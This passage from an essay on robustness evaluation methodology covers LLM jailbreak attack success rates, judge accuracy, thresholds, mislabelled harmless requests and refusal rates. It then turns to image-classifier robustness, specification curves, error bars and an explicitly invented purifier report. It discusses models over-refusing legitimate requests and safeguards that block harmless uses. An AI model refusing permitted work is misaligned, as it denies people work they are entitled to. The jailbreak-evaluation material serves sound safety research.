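*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges do little better than chance. A trained version of the StrongReject judge screened all responses from attacks on four open models, and people then rated 6,642 that it had flagged as harmful. They rated only 1,437 (22%) as harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless responses.) The researchers then tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. The HarmBench classifier, which was 88.3% accurate in Mu's test, was 45% accurate on one model's responses to unmodified requests and 58% accurate on another's. Another judge, JailJudge, had an area under the ROC curve between 0.48 and 0.64 across attacks on one model, so moving its threshold would not have helped.

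The screening explains much of the disagreement. It removed the plain refusals that any judge gets right and kept harmless responses that one judge had already wrongly flagged and others were likely to flag too. Suppose a model gives 900 obvious refusals and 100 doubtful answers. A judge that is right about every refusal and half of the doubtful answers is 95% accurate overall, but no better than chance on the answers that decide the attack success rate. The near-chance results therefore don't show how accurate judges are on ordinary output, but they are relevant to published attack success rates, which count only responses that a judge has flagged. Mu also used a newer language model for most of the judges, though that can't explain the gap for HarmBench, which used its own model.

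Combining several judges doesn't always correct their errors. For some requests in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges agreed almost unanimously but contradicted the human ratings.

The same study also corrected success rates by multiplying each by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that people confirmed. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after this correction. That attack generated up to 10,000 responses per request, which gave the judge many chances to make a mistake. Multiplying by precision removes false successes but doesn't restore missed ones, so it tends to overcorrect. For systems A and B in the example above, it would give 38% and 45% instead of 50%. The researchers had no human labels for responses the first judge had passed as safe, so they couldn't estimate how many real successes that judge had missed.

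### Where a graded score becomes a success

Some judges return a score from 0 to 1, and the evaluator chooses the threshold above which a response counts as a success. JADES has published thresholds of 0.25 and 0.75 for separating failed, partly successful and fully successful attacks. For yes-or-no results, Mu counted partial successes as successes, so the threshold was 0.25. *A Coin Flip for Safety* set the threshold for its first judge at 0.5. On its 1-to-5 scale for human ratings, a response counted as harmful at 3 or above, where 3 meant partial help with significant caveats.

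A high threshold makes a safeguard look more robust if it turns complete answers into partial ones. Suppose safeguard X allows full answers to 10 of 100 harmful requests and blocks the rest, while safeguard Y allows 2 full answers and 30 partial ones. With a threshold of 0.75, which counts only full answers, the attack success rate is 10% against X and 2% against Y. With a threshold of 0.25, which also counts partial answers, the rates are 10% and 32%. Y is better if partial answers are useless to the attacker, and X is better if the attacker can combine several into a complete answer. Evaluators assume one or the other when they choose a threshold, usually without discussing it.

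Judges can also differ in what they grade. StrongReject rates how specific and convincing a response is. The human raters in *A Coin Flip for Safety* looked at whether the model attempted to comply, so instructions that wouldn't work could still count as harmful. If a safeguard leaves a model attempting to comply but giving unusable answers, it would score badly by that standard and might score better by one that requires usable information.

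### Requests that are not harmful

Researchers who report an attack success rate also assume that a good model would refuse every request in the test. Chu and colleagues wrote their 160 requests to violate the usage policies of large AI companies, ten in each of 16 categories. Even with no attack and only one response per request, the success rate ranged from 31% to 52% across models, and in some categories it reached 80% to 94%.

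Chouldechova and colleagues found many of the requests innocuous. One, from the adult content category, asks for tips on using adult dating apps. They also compared the ten requests in the political category with the OpenAI policy that probably applied at the time. They judged that complying would clearly violate the policy in one case, might violate it in seven, and clearly would not in two. Many of these requests only ask whether the model *can* do something, so a model can answer yes and ask for details without producing any campaign material.

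Harmless requests mislabelled as harmful are the counterpart of invalid adversarial examples in image tests, where a classifier loses credit for recognising that the picture has changed. A language model loses credit for answering a reasonable question, which favours safeguards that refuse too much. In the following example, 30 of 100 supposedly harmful requests are harmless.

| | Safeguard P | Safeguard Q |
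|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 5 of 70 | 15 of 70 |
| Harmless requests answered | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Attack success on all 100 | 35% | 15% |
| Attack success on the 70 harmful ones | 7% | 21% |

The full test ranks Q well ahead, although P is better at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones.

Attack success rates are hard to compare between categories because the requests haven't been adjusted to be equally difficult. A higher rate for adult content than for crime may only mean that the adult content requests were milder. *A Coin Flip for Safety* offers a subset of easier-to-judge requests, 41 out of 100, on which judges averaged 70% accuracy. Using only this subset makes the score more dependable, but a safeguard's performance on it may not carry over to the other requests.

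### Refusals of harmless requests

A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, so evaluations should also report a false-alarm rate, as they should for detectors. For a language model, the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless requests that the system refuses.

In several cases in Anthropic's 2026 system cards, a model's handling of legitimate requests changes how its attack success rate should be interpreted. In tests of security-related coding requests, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the opposite pattern. Without its production safeguards, that model helped with harmless and dual-use security tasks (those with both legitimate and harmful uses) more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused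 malicious requests least often. If only attack success rates were reported, Sonnet 5 would appear simply better than its predecessor and Opus 5.5 simply worse than the other models.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) states that Fable 5's safeguards sometimes catch harmless requests but trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes justified blocks and is a share of all sessions, most of which probably have nothing to do with the restricted topics, so it is not a false-alarm rate. If 5% of sessions involved legitimate security work and the safeguards interrupted half of those, those interruptions would account for only 2.5% of all sessions.

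The refusal rate and the attack success rate should also describe the same system. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are one model with different safeguards, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) specifies which version each test used. Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users, rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics. Fable 5.1, the version for general use, has additional classifiers for biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic says these will continue to block some harmless uses because it chose a wider safety margin. Combining Mythos 5.1's refusal rate with Fable 5.1's attack resistance would therefore describe a product that nobody can use.

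## How to report sensitivity to thresholds and metrics

Evaluators can show how far a result depends on their choices by following five steps:

1. List every choice that affects the score, including the norm, the perturbation budget, the test inputs, the rule for a successful attack and the denominator.
2. Give a reason for each choice.
3. Fix the choices, and name one combination as the main result, before seeing how any defence scores.
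4. Repeat the evaluation over a range of alternatives, also fixed in advance.
5. Report how far the score moves over that range and whether the ranking of the defences survives.

The best reasons for choosing a threshold come from how people will use the system, such as the number of attempts a service allows before it locks an account. Consistency with earlier papers that used a perturbation limit of 8/255 is a weaker reason, but it makes results comparable. Evaluators should calibrate a perceptual limit against human judgements before relying on it, and measure a language model's error rates before relying on it as a judge.

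Step 3 applies to the measure but not to the attack. A stronger attack found late in the project can only bring the score closer to the defence's true robustness, but a new success rule chosen late can move the score in whichever direction the evaluators prefer. Evaluators should therefore keep the measure fixed and continue improving the attack, with equal effort against every defence, until the score stops falling.

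### The 2019 checklist

The checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* overlaps with these steps. Carlini and colleagues ask authors to justify the bounds they place on the attacker, report clean accuracy, and plot attack success against the perturbation budget until the attack breaks every image. The last requirement mainly tests the attack. At a maximum-norm budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image plain grey, so a model that still beats random guessing was tested with a faulty attack. Other items also test the attack, by checking that its success never falls as the budget grows and does not rise when the number of attack steps doubles.

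Unlike the checklist, the five steps include choosing the measure before seeing results, testing several scoring rules for a random defence, and checking whether the ranking changes.

Carlini and colleagues warn that their items are neither necessary nor sufficient. A useless defence could pass all of them, and adversarial training, one of the strongest defences of the time, did not pass every one. The same warning applies to the five steps, since an evaluator can test ten perturbation budgets with an attack that fails at all of them.

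### Specification curves

Social scientists have a similar problem, because a result may depend on analysis decisions that could reasonably have gone another way. In *Specification Curve*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015) propose reporting the results of all reasonable analyses instead of a chosen few. One of their examples is a published claim that hurricanes with more feminine names kill more people. Testing it means deciding which extreme storms to leave out, how to measure the femininity of a name, what to control for, and which kind of regression to run.

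The method has three steps. The researchers first list the decisions and the reasonable alternatives for each, then combine the alternatives. A combination is reasonable if it fits the theory, is statistically valid and doesn't duplicate another. The hurricane study had 1,728 such combinations.

They then run all of them, or a random subset if there are too many, and plot the estimates in order of size. A panel underneath marks the decisions behind each estimate, so readers can see which decisions affect the results. The hurricane estimates ranged from one fewer death to 12 more deaths when a hurricane had a feminine name. Most had the sign that the original study predicted, but only 37 of the 1,728 analyses supported its finding.

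The last step tests all the results together. The researchers repeatedly shuffle the names among the storms, which removes any real link between names and deaths, and rerun every analysis each time. This shows them what the curve looks like when there is no effect, so they can judge whether the real curve is unusual. The later journal version, *Specification curve analysis* (2020), covers three findings and calls one robust, one weak and one not robust.

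Multiverse analysis is closely related to specification curve analysis and also runs all plausible combinations of analysis choices. According to FORRT's glossary entry *Specification Curve Analysis*, the two differ in their graphs and in the use of a statistical test. *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025) applies multiverse analysis to a study of software development. Few of the alternative analyses gave a result similar to the original, and those that divided time into periods of 7 or 15 days could not.

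Most of this also applies to robustness. Each combination of norm, budget and scoring rule can be one analysis, with defence A's lead over defence B as the estimate. For the joint test, the evaluator can toss a coin for each image and, if it lands heads, swap A's and B's results on that image under every combination. The evaluator then recalculates every lead. Repeating this many times shows the range of leads to expect if the two defences were equally robust.

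The 1,728 hurricane analyses are attempts to answer the same question, so disagreement among them is a reason to doubt the answer. But robust accuracy at 2/255 and robust accuracy at 16/255 measure different things, and A can be better at one and B at the other, so a change in ranking between budgets is a finding about when to use each defence. A change in ranking is a reason for doubt only when it comes from an arbitrary choice, such as how to count images that human raters can't agree on.

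### Sampling error and paired comparison

Some changes of ranking are only chance, because evaluators test a sample of images. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a score $s$ measured on $n$ inputs, each right or wrong:

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. Several tests of purifiers use 256 images. With that many images, a score of 40% has a standard error of 3.1 points, so the interval is about ±6 points, while a gap of three images is 1.2 points.

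If two defences face different images, the standard errors combine, and the interval for the difference between them is about ±8.5 points. Testing both on the same images usually narrows it. Images that both defences get right, or both get wrong, don't help to tell them apart. Let $b$ be the number of images that only A gets right and $c$ the number that only B gets right. Then

$$\text{difference}=\frac{b-c}{n},\qquad \text{SE}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

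Suppose A gets 112 of 256 images right and B gets 100, with 20 images that only A gets right ($b=20$) and 8 that only B gets right ($c=8$). The difference is 4.7 percentage points, and the paired interval runs from 0.7 to 8.7. Ignoring the pairing would give an interval from about −4 to 13, which includes zero.

A gap of three images isn't significant at the 5% level, even in a paired test. The most favourable case is $b=3$ and $c=0$. If the defences were equally good, each of those three images would be equally likely to favour either one, so all three would favour the same defence a quarter of the time. At least six images would all have to favour the same defence to bring that chance below 5%.

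In Kassis and colleagues' majority-vote test of DiffPure, DiffHammer and the full-gradient attack differed by three images, which is therefore no evidence that either attack is stronger. Under the worst-of-10 rule they differed by 18 images, or 7.0 points. That exceeds even the unpaired interval of ±5.9 points, so chance is a less convincing explanation, although this was one of several comparisons.

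Running a randomised defence more times on the same images doesn't replace testing more images. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes between noise from rerunning a model on the same questions and noise from the choice of questions. Averaging over runs reduces only the first. Du and colleagues evaluated DiffPure three times on the same 60 images. With one run per image, robust accuracy was 48.33%, 56.67% and 58.33%. With 50 runs per image, it was 55.00%, 56.67% and 58.33%, so the range fell from 10 points to 3.33. But the uncertainty from testing only 60 images is still about ±12.5 points.

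For the same reason, neither ten runs on each of 256 images nor ten rewordings of each of 256 prompts give 2,560 independent results. Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test.

### Attack effort

A sweep over budgets or scoring rules is informative only if the attack is strong enough at every setting. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) held the Euclidean perturbation budget at 0.25 and changed only the number of attack steps. It tested 42 pretrained image networks, each with a simple classifier on top, on 994 photographs. ViT-B/16 withstood a 10-step attack on 60.1% of the images it had first classified correctly, but a 200-step attack on only 8.4%. DINO ViT-S/16 lost only 2.0 percentage points between the two attacks, while 17 of the 42 networks lost at least 20.

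The 10-step scores gave no hint of which networks would collapse. Their rank correlation with the later loss was −0.006, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A different quantity from the same short attack did much better, with a correlation of 0.811. Huang and colleagues call it drift:

$$\rho_{10}=\frac{D_{10}-D_{1}}{L}$$

The margin is the model's score for the correct class minus its score for the closest rival. $D_{10}$ is how far the 10-step attack lowers the margin, $D_1$ is how far a single step lowers it, and $L$ is the drop that the gradient at the original image predicts. If $D_{10}$ is much larger than $D_1$, more steps will probably lower the margin further.

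The 200-step test took 41.03 GPU-hours for all the networks, compared with 2.15 for the 10-step test, so evaluators can use drift to help decide which networks to run the longer test on. If they could run it on only 11 networks, choosing those with the most drift would find 11 of the 17 fragile ones. Choosing by 10-step score would find five, about as many as choosing at random.

Most of these networks had no defence. Huang and colleagues compared four adversarially trained networks with ordinary counterparts. The measured robustness of those four did not fall when the attack went from 10 to 200 steps, though a Euclidean perturbation budget of 0.25 is a mild test for such models.

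The defence in *DRIFT* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025; unrelated to Huang and colleagues' measure) shows what can happen to a robustness curve. It passes each image through one of four small filters, chosen at random, before classification. The developer trains the filters so that their gradients point in different directions, which makes it harder to find a perturbation that works against all of them. The table gives robust accuracy under maximum-norm perturbations for ViT-B/16 on ImageNet. In the last three columns, the attacker knows the defence and averages the gradient over 5, 10 or 20 random samples at each step.

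| Budget | Defence unknown | Known, 5 samples | Known, 10 samples | Known, 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 76.13% | 74.55% | 64.50% | 60.79% |
| 4/255 | 74.66% | 57.62% | 44.39% | 38.57% |
| 8/255 | 68.25% | 37.51% | 24.81% | 18.47% |
| 20/255 | 58.62% | – | – | – |

The first results column, where the model looks remarkably robust with 58.62% accuracy even at 20/255, gives what Guesmi and Shafique describe as an upper bound. The other columns show that this bound is loose, since accuracy at 8/255 is 50 points lower once the attacker knows the defence and uses 20 samples. Carlini and colleagues call tests by an attacker who doesn't know the defence "of very limited utility", and testing at five budgets doesn't make such a test more useful.

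The informed attack hadn't reached its limit either. Going from 10 to 20 samples still removed 6.34 points at 8/255, so it fails the doubling test. The paper's main results for informed attackers use only five samples and give 56.74% at 4/255, about 18 points above the 20-sample figure. There are only four filters, so an evaluator could probably avoid the sampling noise by averaging over all of them.

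Too little attack effort also distorts the shape of a curve. Increasing the samples from 5 to 20 lowered DRIFT's accuracy by 5.8 points at 1/255 but by 19 points at 4/255 and 8/255. An attack that is nearly strong enough at small budgets can leave the curve much too high at larger ones. Evaluators therefore need to run the doubling test at the largest budget as well as the reference budget.

### A worked report for a purifier

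**All the names and numbers in this example are invented.** To protect a service that classifies uploaded pictures, a company is choosing between a diffusion purifier, P, and a classifier, T, adversarially trained in the maximum norm at 8/255. If it chose P, the service would purify each upload once. The service blocks users after ten failed attempts.

Before testing, the evaluators specify their main result as the share of images for which all ten attack attempts fail at a budget of 8/255 in the maximum norm. They choose ten because of the service's limit and 8/255 because other papers use it. The alternatives are one and 100 attempts, three other budgets in the maximum norm, and three in the Euclidean norm. They leave out majority voting because the service wouldn't use it.

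The evaluators test both systems on the same 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with attacks designed for each system and each norm. They save every attacked image and put it through P 100 times with fresh noise. The first run gives the one-attempt score and the first ten give the ten-attempt score. T has no random components, so it needs only one run. At every setting, doubling the attack steps or the number of runs averaged for P's gradient changes the score by at most one point.

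| Norm and budget | P, 1 attempt | P, 10 attempts | P, 100 attempts | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 93% | 83% | 70% | 88% |
| Maximum, 2/255 | 81% | 67% | 53% | 81% |
| Maximum, 4/255 | 67% | 50% | 38% | 73% |
| **Maximum, 8/255** | 50% | **32%** | 21% | **54%** |
| Maximum, 12/255 | 32% | 17% | 10% | 34% |
| Euclidean, 0.25 | 83% | 70% | 57% | 76% |
| Euclidean, 0.5 | 75% | 59% | 45% | 60% |
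| Euclidean, 1.0 | 51% | 34% | 22% | 26% |

In the main result, P classifies 317 images correctly under attack and T classifies 540 correctly. T is right on 283 images that P gets wrong, and P is right on 60 that T gets wrong, so T leads by 22.3 percentage points, with a paired 95% interval from 18.9 to 25.7.

T also leads at every other budget in the maximum norm if the attacker has ten or 100 attempts. With one attempt, the two are level at 2/255, and T's two-point lead at 12/255 could be chance. In the Euclidean norm, the order depends on the number of attempts. P leads at all three budgets with one attempt, and T leads at all three with 100. With ten, T leads at 0.25, P leads at 1.0, and the evaluators call the result at 0.5 a tie. There, P alone gets 118 images right and T alone gets 126, so T is ahead by 0.8 ± 3.1 points.

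Next the evaluators check whether the successful attacks preserved the true label. Three raters label 200 of the 683 attacked images that P got wrong at the main setting and 200 of the 460 that T got wrong, mixed with 200 images on which the attack failed. The raters aren't told which images are which. In the samples, 12 of P's 200 errors and 40 of T's 200 no longer fit the original label. At these rates, the same would be true of about 41 of all P's errors and 92 of T's. Counting all of these as failed attacks would raise P's score from 32% to at most 36% and T's from 54% to at most 63%. Even if only P's score rose, T would still lead by 18 points, so the doubtful labels don't affect the choice.

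The summary might read, "At 8/255, T withstands the attack on 54% of images and P withstands ten attempts on 32%. If attackers can retry ten times, T is better at every maximum-norm threshold. Against Euclidean perturbations of 1.0, P is better unless attackers can retry many more than ten times." Readers with a different service can find the relevant row and column in the table.

Real purifiers also behave differently in the two norms. Du and colleagues tested DiffPure on 510 images at 8/255 in the maximum norm and 0.5 in the Euclidean norm. Averaging 50 runs instead of using one lowered robust accuracy from 43.53% to 41.76% in the maximum norm but raised it from 70.00% to 77.65% in the Euclidean norm, a larger effect that a test in the maximum norm alone would have missed.

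### Cost, leaderboards and large tables

Such a report takes a lot of computing, which is a serious objection for slow purifiers. For a purifier that runs 1,500 steps per image, Du and colleagues give 13 minutes per image for a standard evaluation and 27 seconds for rescoring a saved attacked image. At those rates, attacking 1,000 images at seven settings would take about 1,500 hours, and rescoring them all would take about 53. Extra scoring runs therefore add little computing time, while extra norms and budgets add a lot. Testing all 1,000 images at the main setting but only 200 at each of the others would cut the attack time to about 480 hours. Results at the other settings would then have an interval of about ±7 points, which is narrow enough to show a large reversal.

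Some checks need no new attack. An evaluator can use existing results to change the denominator or the treatment of ambiguous images, and a published distribution of $p$ allows similar checks for certified defences. For classifiers without random components, the minimum-norm attacks that Scionis and colleagues combined give a full curve of robust accuracy against perturbation size, with roughly the same computation as one ordinary test.

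A leaderboard with one number per model is still useful, because nobody can compare a hundred models by reading a hundred tables. However, Wang points out that one error bar per model doesn't generally work, since the uncertainty of a difference depends on which two models are being compared. Two versions of the same defence may fail on nearly the same images, so a two-point gap between them can be reliable when the same gap between unrelated defences is not. A leaderboard could keep its reference score for sorting and also publish each model's result on each image, so that readers can make paired comparisons. Replacing the score with the Defense Optimality Index would change how the budgets are weighted but wouldn't solve this problem.

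Large tables have the drawback of giving authors more results to choose from. In the invented report, P's developer could advertise 75% against 60%, and T's could advertise 54% against 21%. Researchers make such choices in real papers too. Guesmi and Shafique tested DRIFT on a ResNet-v2 classifier against attackers who know the defence. Their table includes 53.78% under one attack and 60.19% under a weaker one, and their discussion quotes the 60.19%. Carlini and colleagues recommend counting an input as broken if any of the attacks breaks it, which would give at most 53.78%.

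Authors can also pad a table by adding ten small budgets at which a favoured defence leads, then say that it leads in most settings. The share of settings won is therefore a poor summary unless the evaluator fixed the settings in advance and left out near-duplicates. Chance can also produce apparent differences. With 21 independent comparisons between two equally good defences, the probability of at least one "significant" difference at the 5% level is 66%. Comparisons on the same images are not independent, so the true probability would be lower, and the coin-toss test accounts for this.

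A smaller table may also be better for readers. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (2026), a paper on decisions in data analysis, cites recent work suggesting that a few well-grounded analyses often give clearer insight than a massive multiverse of them. Carlini and colleagues similarly prefer a short table of varied, carefully tuned attacks to a huge one of near-identical attacks.

An author could still run every evaluation first and choose the main result afterwards. Simonsohn and colleagues suggest preregistering specification curves, which means publishing a dated plan before the analysis. Developers of defences could also preregister their metric and range of settings. They could release the model, the code and the attacked images so that others can test the settings they left out. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues counted only one paper re-evaluating earlier defences for every ten that proposed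 new ones.
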